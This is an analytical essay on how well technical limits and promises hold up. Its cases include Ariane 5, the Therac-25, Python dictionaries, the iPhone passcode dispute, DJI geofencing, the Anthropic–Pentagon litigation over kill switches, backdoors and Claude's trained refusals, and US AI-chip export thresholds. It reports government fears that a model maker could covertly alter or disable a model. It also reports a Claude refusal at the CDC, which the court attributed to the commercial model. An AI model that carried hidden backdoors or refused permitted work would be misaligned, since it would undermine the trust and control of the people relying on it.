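A realistic test would probably have caught the problem. The project had planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the crash, simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The board also blamed the unit's specification for not listing the restrictions on its use. It wrote that such a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have shown that the unit did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory.

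### Whether a written precondition would have saved the rocket

Within a few months, two computer scientists proposed a way to write such limits into the software itself. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the crash a "reuse specification error." Meyer had created a programming language, Eiffel, around the method they recommended. In design by contract, programmers attach three kinds of condition to a piece of software:

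- A precondition is what must be true before the software runs. Whoever uses the software has to make sure of it.
- A postcondition is what the software promises to have achieved when it finishes, provided the precondition held.
- An invariant is something that must be true before and after every operation, for instance that the number of items in a list is never negative.

A simplified contract for the conversion on Ariane might look like this:

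```
convert (bias: real): integer
    require   -32768 <= bias <= 32767
    ensure    result = bias, rounded to a whole number
```

The line beginning with `require` is the precondition. It states what the next team has to check, though it doesn't make the conversion any safer on its own. Jézéquel and Meyer thought it would probably have prevented the crash. A computer can check preconditions automatically during testing, which might have caught the error. More importantly, they thought, any competent quality team would have compared each precondition with the new rocket and noticed the conflict. They accepted the decision to leave the bias unprotected, since engineers needn't guard against something they have proved impossible. This is generous, because the board found that nobody had fully analysed the bias. But Jézéquel and Meyer found it unacceptable to reuse the software without a precise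 statement of what it required.

Ken Garlington, who had developed flight-control software for military aircraft since 1984, was not convinced. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, argued that a written precondition would have helped only if

- the programmers had included it and got it right,
- the reviewers had the expertise to spot the problem,
- they read the code rather than other documents,
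- they picked out this condition from a great many others, and
- they had the flight data for Ariane 5.

He had reasons to doubt each of these. The programmers thought an overflow was very unlikely, so they might not have written a condition about it. The company that made the unit was not responsible for the whole rocket. The partners had deliberately left the trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a reviewer would have had to question a decision that everyone had accepted.

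Garlington also found mistakes in the precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer had published as their example. It applied to a conversion from one integer to another, but the real error occurred when converting a floating-point number, so the software would have failed before reaching the check. It also set an upper limit but no lower one. The missing limit would not have mattered on 4 June, when the number was too high, and even a faulty condition might have prompted someone to ask how large the bias could get. Still, two experts made these mistakes even though they were writing after the accident and had the inquiry's findings.

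Automatic checks have their own difficulties. Garlington's earlier draft, *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (1997), points out that tests using Ariane 4's flight data would never have violated the precondition. Leaving the checks on in flight would have used scarce computing time, and somebody would still have had to decide what the unit should do when a check failed. The specification already required it to shut down, and that response caused the loss of the rocket.

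Jézéquel later gave up much of the stronger claim. He agreed that design by contract was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent the crash, but wrote that engineers needed to check a component's specifications before putting it into a different system. The web page with his comments also reproduces criticism from Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language in which the original software was written.

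Garlington has the better argument about "probably". But his objections mostly concern where the limit should be written and who would read it, and they don't show that writing it down is pointless. The unit's supplier could have known the limit, and the company responsible for the whole rocket had access to the trajectory, but someone needed to compare the two. A limit declared in the unit's specification would have been more likely to reach someone who knew the trajectory than a comment in the source code, which might never have reached them, especially if a rule had required the rocket's builders to test the unit against their own flight plan. The board recommended both measures, and neither requires a particular programming language.

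### Therac-25

The flight of Ariane 5 exposed old software to conditions it could not handle. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the hardware that had kept the software's faults from hurting anyone.

Before the Therac-25, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built two machines with a French partner, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that both were versions of older machines that worked without a computer. The computer made them more convenient, but they kept their hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam from coming on when the machine is set up wrongly. AECL based the Therac-25's software on the Therac-6's and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, but replaced some of the hardware interlocks with software checks.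 Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six known accidents involving massive overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times as strong hit a metal target, and a filter evened out the X-rays this produced. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could hit the patient directly and burn them.

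On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip. She quickly moved the cursor back and corrected it. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and, because of a programming error, missed changes made during most of that time. The screen showed an electron treatment and the turntable moved to match, but the beam was still set for X-rays. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain, and its display showed that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the man had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months after the accident. Three weeks after his accident, the same sequence killed another patient there.

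The Therac-20 had the same software error. At a University of Chicago centre that trained radiation therapists, fuses and circuit breakers on the Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then not at all for months. After the accidents in Tyler, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, worked out that the students were triggering the bug by making many mistakes and correcting them in unusual ways. Protective circuits then kept the beam from coming on. The tripped fuses and breakers had been signs of a potentially lethal fault for years, but everyone took them for a nuisance because the hardware made the fault harmless.

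The claim "this software cannot overdose a patient" was therefore true of the Therac-20, at least for this bug, but only because the machine had hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. The software's good safety record in one machine does not carry over to a machine with different hardware.

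They could not find out much about how AECL had developed the software, so it isn't clear whether anyone there consciously reasoned that the software had proved reliable in the older machines. But in its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out any remaining programming errors on the ground that testing and field use had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20.

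AECL repeatedly told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. After the first accident, in Georgia, its engineers told the hospital's physicist that the beam could not fail to spread properly. In February 1986 it sent a hospital in Yakima, Washington, two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's burns. A month later, according to Leveson and Turner, one of its engineers said much the same in Tyler. The Yakima hospital had another reason to believe AECL, which had modified the machines in September 1985 after an accident in Ontario. AECL claimed that this made them safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, although it had never established what caused the accident.

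Fixing the bug behind the Tyler deaths would not have made the machine safe either. In January 1987 a different error gave another patient in Yakima an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Each time the software ran a certain routine while preparing for treatment, it added one to a counter that could go no higher than 255. On every 256th pass the number became too large for the space allotted to it, as on Ariane 5, and the counter went back to zero. The software took zero to mean that it need not check the turntable, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment.

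By then the US Food and Drug Administration had stopped trusting software fixes alone and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL agreed to add one, along with a circuit that would cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. These changes restored some of the independent protection that the older machines had. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

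AECL could have written a general condition, such as "use this software only with independent hardware interlocks", even though apparently nobody there knew about the editing bug. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident. Such a record is useful even when a part stays in the same product, because a vendor's update can remove a limit, or the maker can change the part after the safety analysis, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

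### Python's dictionaries and Go's maps

Sometimes developers notice that people have started to rely on a fact about a system, and promise to keep it true. This happened with dictionaries in the programming language Python. A dictionary stores values under keys, much as a phone book stores numbers under names. For most of Python's history, programs could not rely on getting a dictionary's entries in any particular order.

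That changed in practice with Python 3.6, released in December 2016. A redesign based on a proposal by Raymond Hettinger, one of Python's core developers, kept entries in the order the programmer added them. But the release notes, quoted in the blog post *Python 3.7* (2018), called this "an implementation detail" that "should not be relied upon". An implementation detail is something a program currently does but its makers may change without warning, whereas a guarantee is a promise that users can build on and that anyone writing another version of the program must also keep.

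A year later Python's developers decided to guarantee that dictionaries keep their order. Guido van Rossum, who created Python and had the final say over the language at the time, wrote "Make it so" in a mailing list discussion titled *Guarantee ordered dict literals in v3.7?* (van Rossum, 2017). The guarantee became part of the language specification with Python 3.7 in 2018. Dictionaries in 3.6 had already kept their order, so the main change for users was that they could now rely on it.

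The guarantee that Python dictionaries keep their insertion order let users write simpler programs. Before that, anyone who needed a fixed order was supposed to use a special type called OrderedDict. Hettinger (2017) wrote that this advice now seemed superfluous and suggested replacing some uses of OrderedDict in Python's own standard library with plain dictionaries. People came to depend on the guarantee. In a forum thread called *Can I rely on dict insertion order*, a programmer described being shocked by a suggestion that the order might still be an implementation detail, because "much of my code now relies on this."

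The guarantee constrains people who write other versions of Python, because it covers those versions as well as the standard one, where the order first appeared. Baker and Coghlan (2017) reported that Jython, which runs on the Java platform, would have no difficulty complying. MicroPython, a version for very small computers, would have to either redesign its dictionaries or choose between keeping the order and keeping lookups equally fast however large the dictionary grew. The guarantee also limits future designers of the standard version, who can no longer adopt a faster or smaller design if it scrambles the order.

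The wording of the promise determined how much freedom implementers lost. The developers had considered a weaker promise, under which a dictionary would keep its order only until the program first deleted an entry. Van Rossum preferred the stronger promise, although he recognised that it might mean more work for implementers. The stronger promise is easier for users to remember, but it rules out more designs.

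Python's guarantee of dictionary order worked well because the developers had tried out the behaviour in a released version and consulted people who would have to reproduce it. The guarantee isn't legally binding, and the developers could change the specification again, but doing so would break a great many programs. As far as the published terms show, OpenAI's cloud-only deployment is similar to dictionary order in Python 3.6, in that it describes how the system works now without guaranteeing that it will stay that way. The difference is that Python's developers told users not to rely on the order.

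Go, a programming language developed at Google, doesn't guarantee the order of entries in a map, its equivalent of a dictionary. Programmers tend to ignore such warnings if the order always happens to be the same, so Go deliberately varies it, and a program that goes through the same map twice may get two different orders. Anyone who needs a fixed order has to sort the keys, which is a small nuisance. But the variation lets Go's developers redesign maps without breaking programs that had come to depend on an accidental order, and a programmer who does depend on one will probably find out during testing.

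## Limits that the maker can change

A limit on what a program will do is often a few lines of code or a setting, and whoever issues the next version can remove it. Most limits in software lack the protection that Python's promise to keep dictionary items in insertion order has, which its developers would find hard to withdraw because so many programs now depend on it.

On many devices, only one company can change such limits. For instance, before an iPhone installs new system software, it checks for a digital signature that can be produced only with a secret key held by Apple. A thief who writes a version of the software with no passcode screen can't sign it, so the phone won't install it. Signing protects the passcode screen from thieves, customers and the police, but not from Apple, since the phone will install whatever Apple has signed. The limit therefore lasts only as long as Apple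 wants to keep it and keeps the key secure.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

When Apple released iOS 8 in September 2014, it said on its website that it could not bypass customers' passcodes and was therefore technically unable to carry out government warrants for the data on phones running the new system. Apple had often extracted such data from older phones for the police. iOS 8 encrypted most of the data on a phone with a key that depended on both the owner's passcode and a number built into the phone's processor, and Apple kept no record of either.

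Apple was right that it could not decrypt the data directly. But a four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, and somebody holding the phone could try them all if nothing prevented it. The protections against this were mostly software. The phone imposed longer and longer waits after wrong guesses, and owners could set it to erase its data after ten.

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to provide software for one phone that would turn off the automatic erasing, remove the added waits and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The phone had belonged to the employer of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. The FBI couldn't install its own software because that software would have lacked Apple's signature. According to Apple's published figures, the hardware took about 80 milliseconds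 to check a guess, so without those limits a computer could have tried every four-digit code in about 13 minutes.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, replied that the government was asking for something the company did not have and considered too dangerous to create. An Apple manager estimated in a court filing that six to ten employees could write the software in two to four weeks. So when Apple said "could not" in 2014, it meant only that it couldn't do it with the software it had then. Apple fought the order, and in March the government dropped the case because someone else had found a way into the phone. No higher court ruled on whether a judge can make a company write software to defeat its own security.

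A company can sometimes give up the power to change a limit. Apple's security guide describes machines that guard the recovery data for customers' stored passwords and destroy a customer's record after too many wrong guesses. Apple says it has destroyed the access cards that would allow anyone to change the software on those machines. It could still buy different machines for future records, but it cannot quietly loosen the limit on the existing ones. This is a much stronger assurance than the one about iOS 8, but it also means Apple can't fix a fault in that software.

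### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, graphics cards for video games were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In February Nvidia, which designs the chips for these cards, announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Some people expected miners to avoid the limit by altering the driver, the program through which a computer controls the card. An Nvidia spokesman said this wouldn't work, because the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software checked one another in a secure handshake.

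Within a month, Nvidia itself removed the limit from some cards. A beta driver it released to developers in March let those cards mine at full speed. Nvidia said it had mistakenly included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver. By then people were sharing copies, which still worked on cards already sold. Nvidia released a revised limiter that spring, but only on newly made cards.

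The handshake worked as designed. It was meant to reject drivers that Nvidia had not approved, and this driver came from Nvidia. The company also had no motive to remove the limit, since it had announced the limiter only weeks before and wanted to sell miners a separate line of cards.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began adding geofencing to its products in 2013. The drones used satellite positioning and would not take off in or fly into certain areas, such as the surroundings of major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025 DJI removed most of these restrictions in the United States. Its app now displays the restricted areas published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and warns pilots who are about to enter one, but they can dismiss the warning and fly on. Drones that people already owned changed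 too when their owners installed the update.

The announcement came days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. The collision probably didn't prompt the change, since DJI had done the same in several European countries a year earlier. The company argued that the law makes pilots responsible for where their drones fly, and that authorities could now identify offenders more easily because drones had to broadcast an ID. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, thought the change could greatly affect safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace.

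No US rule required DJI to include geofencing, so the company was free to remove it. Flying a drone into restricted airspace without permission is still illegal, but that rule applies to the pilot and does little to stop one who doesn't know about it or doesn't care. The old software stopped many such pilots, and the public had no say in losing that protection.

### How small risks add up over many releases

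A long series of releases may well remove a safety property even if each release is unlikely to. Suppose each new release of a product has a 5% chance of removing the property, a figure made up to show the arithmetic. The property then has a 95% chance of surviving one release and about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of surviving two. If p is the risk per release, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 releases at 5%, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A product with monthly updates reaches 20 releases in less than two years.

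| Risk per release | Survives 5 releases | Survives 10 | Survives 20 | Survives 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

The calculation assumes that each release carries the same 5% risk, whatever happened in earlier ones. In practice, a careful maker may run an automatic test for the property before every release, which keeps the risk close to zero as long as somebody maintains the test, while a careless maker has no test. Suppose half of all products face no risk and the other half face a 10% risk per release. The average risk at the first release is still 5%, but 56% of the products keep the property through 20 releases, compared with 36% in the original calculation. A product that has kept the property through many releases is also more likely to come from a careful maker.

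A maker's record of keeping a limit in place is less reassuring when the risk is that the maker will decide to remove it. DJI kept its geofencing through more than a decade of updates and then ended it as a matter of policy, which nobody could have predicted from the number of updates. A court order or a new owner can also lead to a limit being removed.

The formula also gives only the chance that a property survives without a break, and a maker can restore a property it has removed. Restoring it helps if customers have to run the latest version, but owners of early RTX 3060 cards could keep the faulty driver.

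### Anthropic's claim that it has no kill switch

Some customers want the opposite assurance, that the maker cannot change or disable a product after delivering it. Nvidia has given this assurance about the chips it exports, and Anthropic gave it to the courts about Claude in 2026. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon feared, among other things, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal ruling on the news blog Bot Mutiny.

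The evidence for this claim appears in detail in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on the platforms of other companies. Anthropic's part in deploying a model ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to evidence that the government did not rebut:

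- A deployed model is static, so it doesn't change or degrade on its own.
- Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model once it is running, and cannot see what the military types into it.
- Anthropic can't update Claude the way companies update ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
- Before a new model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these tests.

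Anthropic has a better case than Apple had in 2014, because it can train a new Claude but cannot put it on a classified network unless the customer agrees. Apple could write and sign new software that a phone would accept.

The claim is true only of copies that run on somebody else's computers. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own service, and a government can order the company to do so. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026).

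Anthropic's lack of access also left it with no technical means of enforcing its red lines, even though its clause on autonomous weapons was stronger than OpenAI's. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov did include a monitoring program that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the program could not block anything. This weakens the suggestion in Zvi's account of the contracts that Anthropic had technical layers comparable to OpenAI's.

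### The government's reply

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, which he called "drift", and that "a black box controlled by a hostile party" could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

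Judge Lin found nothing in the government's records to explain how Anthropic could do any of this to a model already in use. The records also contained nothing about the Pentagon's ability to test each new model, or about why such tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases. During the lawsuit the government backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not rely on Anthropic "to ensure the integrity of its models" because the company had behaved with growing hostility in the press.

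It is reasonable to ask about trust, because a customer who can't inspect a product has to depend on its maker. But Lin did not believe this was the government's real reason. She pointed out that days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. And while the case went on, agencies were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model in sensitive work. Neither the proposal nor the discussions fit well with a fear that the company would sabotage its own product.

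On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and gone beyond the law the government relied on, Section 3252 of Title 10. That section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin concluded that Anthropic did not fit this definition.

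### "Trapped in amber"

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

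According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The majority did not need to find a kill switch to make this argument. A promise that nobody can tamper with today's copy does not cover next year's model. The Pentagon could refuse to install a new Claude whose restrictions it disliked, but it would then be left with an old one while its rivals moved ahead. Models improve so quickly that this would be a serious disadvantage, which gives Anthropic some influence even without any access to the network.

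The D.C. Circuit majority was also concerned about restrictions already in the model. A refusal trained into Claude works without any connection to Anthropic, so the absence of a remote switch doesn't address this concern. The court noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles the company wrote, and has blocked it from performing certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. The court added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

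At least one of those occasions is weaker evidence than it sounds. The government relied repeatedly on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The two courts also gave different weight to a question that an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in a military operation. In the appeals court's view, this dispute left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that, before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and that the government could not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

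The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the second law. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its use. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, Anthropic's actions could meet the definition whatever its motive.

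| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Treatment of the "no kill switch" claim | Accepted as undisputed; the government had no evidence of a backdoor | Insufficient, because training shapes each new version |
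| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed less about the law than the outcomes suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. They disagreed mainly about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

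### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" far too broadly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should be read in light of those terms. On her reading, quoted by CCIA, the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Anthropic had deceived nobody, since it had stated its restrictions openly in its terms. In a passage that Bot Mutiny reproduces, she wrote that Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

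She also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

This is a strong objection, because the amber argument applies to every company that trains models. OpenAI also shapes each new version of its models, and its safety stack lets it block requests more directly than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. If control over the next version is enough to make a supplier a risk, OpenAI is a risk too. Anthropic differed in refusing to allow all lawful uses. The majority could answer that the refusal matters because it shows how a supplier is likely to use its control. But that is a judgment about the supplier's intentions, and the majority had said that Anthropic's reasons for its actions are irrelevant to the definition.

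The amber argument is stronger as engineering than as law. It points to a real gap in Anthropic's assurance, which covers a particular copy of Claude when the customer needs a succession of copies. The Pentagon's tests narrow that gap but may not close it. The testers give a model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses, so they could miss a change that appears only in rare situations. Rao made a related point at the hearing in May, when she called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

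Legally, the argument had to justify a ban, which the 2018 act allows only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Pentagon could, for example, have asked for notice of changes in training, or for the right to keep using an older model while it tested the new one. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. That explains why he might not want to sort permitted uses from forbidden ones, but not why terms about new versions would have been unworkable.

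### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also objects that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required. The panel had held that any such error was harmless because the company later received the evidence against it, responded and lost.

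The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless the court grants a rehearing and changes the result, or the Supreme Court intervenes. Lin's ruling on the other law does not remove it.

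## Export controls written around technical limits

DJI could drop its no-fly zones because no rule required them. A binding rule removes that choice. But if the rule sets a technical limit, a maker can comply fully and still sell a product that is almost as useful for the purpose the government wanted to prevent. This has happened repeatedly with US export controls on AI chips.

### The October 2022 thresholds

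In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Its reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), included China's use of such chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens. Nobody can tell from a chip whether its buyer will do any of this, so the bureau defined the controlled chips by two measurements. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

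- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

The first condition matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The second multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800.

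Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre chip since 2020, narrowly met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the figures. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, a version of the newer H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers who used the chip. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter more for scientific simulation than for AI.

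The bureau's threshold covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher link speed, so Nvidia could not comply by selling an A100 with a software setting that a customer might undo. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. Nobody has publicly shown otherwise, so this limit has held up better than the one Nvidia had put on cryptocurrency mining. But it limited link speed, while the government was worried about how well the chip could train AI models.

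### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau wrote that some chips outside the original rule had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed link speed as a test, as National Law Review also reports, and based the new thresholds on two formulas:

```
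total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in mm²
```

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations, so the formula contains a 2. Total processing performance is therefore usually the speed on the datasheet times the bit length. The die area counts only the chip's logic silicon that uses modern "non-planar" transistors.

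From November 2023, a data-centre chip needed a licence for export to China if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Exporters could ship some chips below these thresholds after notifying the bureau, unless the bureau objected within 25 days. This lower tier covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

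The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones. If Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a performance of 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy twice as many. But each half would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and it would still need a licence.

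The table applies both rules to four chips, using Nvidia's published specifications and, for the H20, widely reported ones.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
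| A800 | 400 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H800's performance was more than three times the 2022 rule's threshold, but its slower links allowed Nvidia to sell it freely in China until the 2023 rule.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. Its performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and dividing by its die area of 814 mm² gives a density of 2.9. Both figures are just low enough, and a chip 1.4% faster would have reached 2,400 and fallen into the lower tier. The H20 has a low density partly because it does much less computing than the H100 on a die of the same size.

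### How DeepSeek worked with slower links

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company arranged the work so that the chips spent little time waiting for data.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each piece of text, or token, passes through only a few of them. Each of these layers has 256 experts, eight of which are chosen for each token, and one additional expert that every token uses. During training, DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's NVLink connected the chips within a server, and a slower network called InfiniBand connected the servers. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, its data had to cross the slower network eight times.

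DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers. The data crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside. Moving data between servers still took about as long as computing, so the engineers wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that overlaps the two. The chips work on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also avoided using tensor parallelism during training, because it splits a single calculation across several chips and depends heavily on fast links between them.

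For these methods, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to move data, which left fewer for calculation. Its engineers asked chip makers for hardware that would take over this job. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* also estimates how fast the model could answer users. The theoretical limit was 67 tokens per second with InfiniBand connections and about 1,200 with a newer Nvidia system that connects 72 chips by very fast links. Neither figure was measured, but the comparison suggests how much hardware still mattered to a company with excellent software.

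V3 is good evidence that slowing the links, on its own, was a poor way to stop a capable company from training a strong model. This supports the bureau's decision to drop link speed as a test. V3 is much weaker evidence against limiting processing power, because the H800 had almost as much of it as the H100. It also did not test the 2023 rule, since Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until that rule took effect. DeepSeek's methods would also help an American developer with better chips, especially since they mostly deal with traffic between servers, which the H800's slower NVLink did not affect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

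### From the H20 to the H200

The 2023 formulas measured calculation speed but not memory speed. A model's chips have to read its parameters from memory for each new token they generate, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second, more than the original H100, which made it good for running finished models even though it was weak for training them. Running models became more important from late 2024, as developers released models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

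In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link speeds. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.

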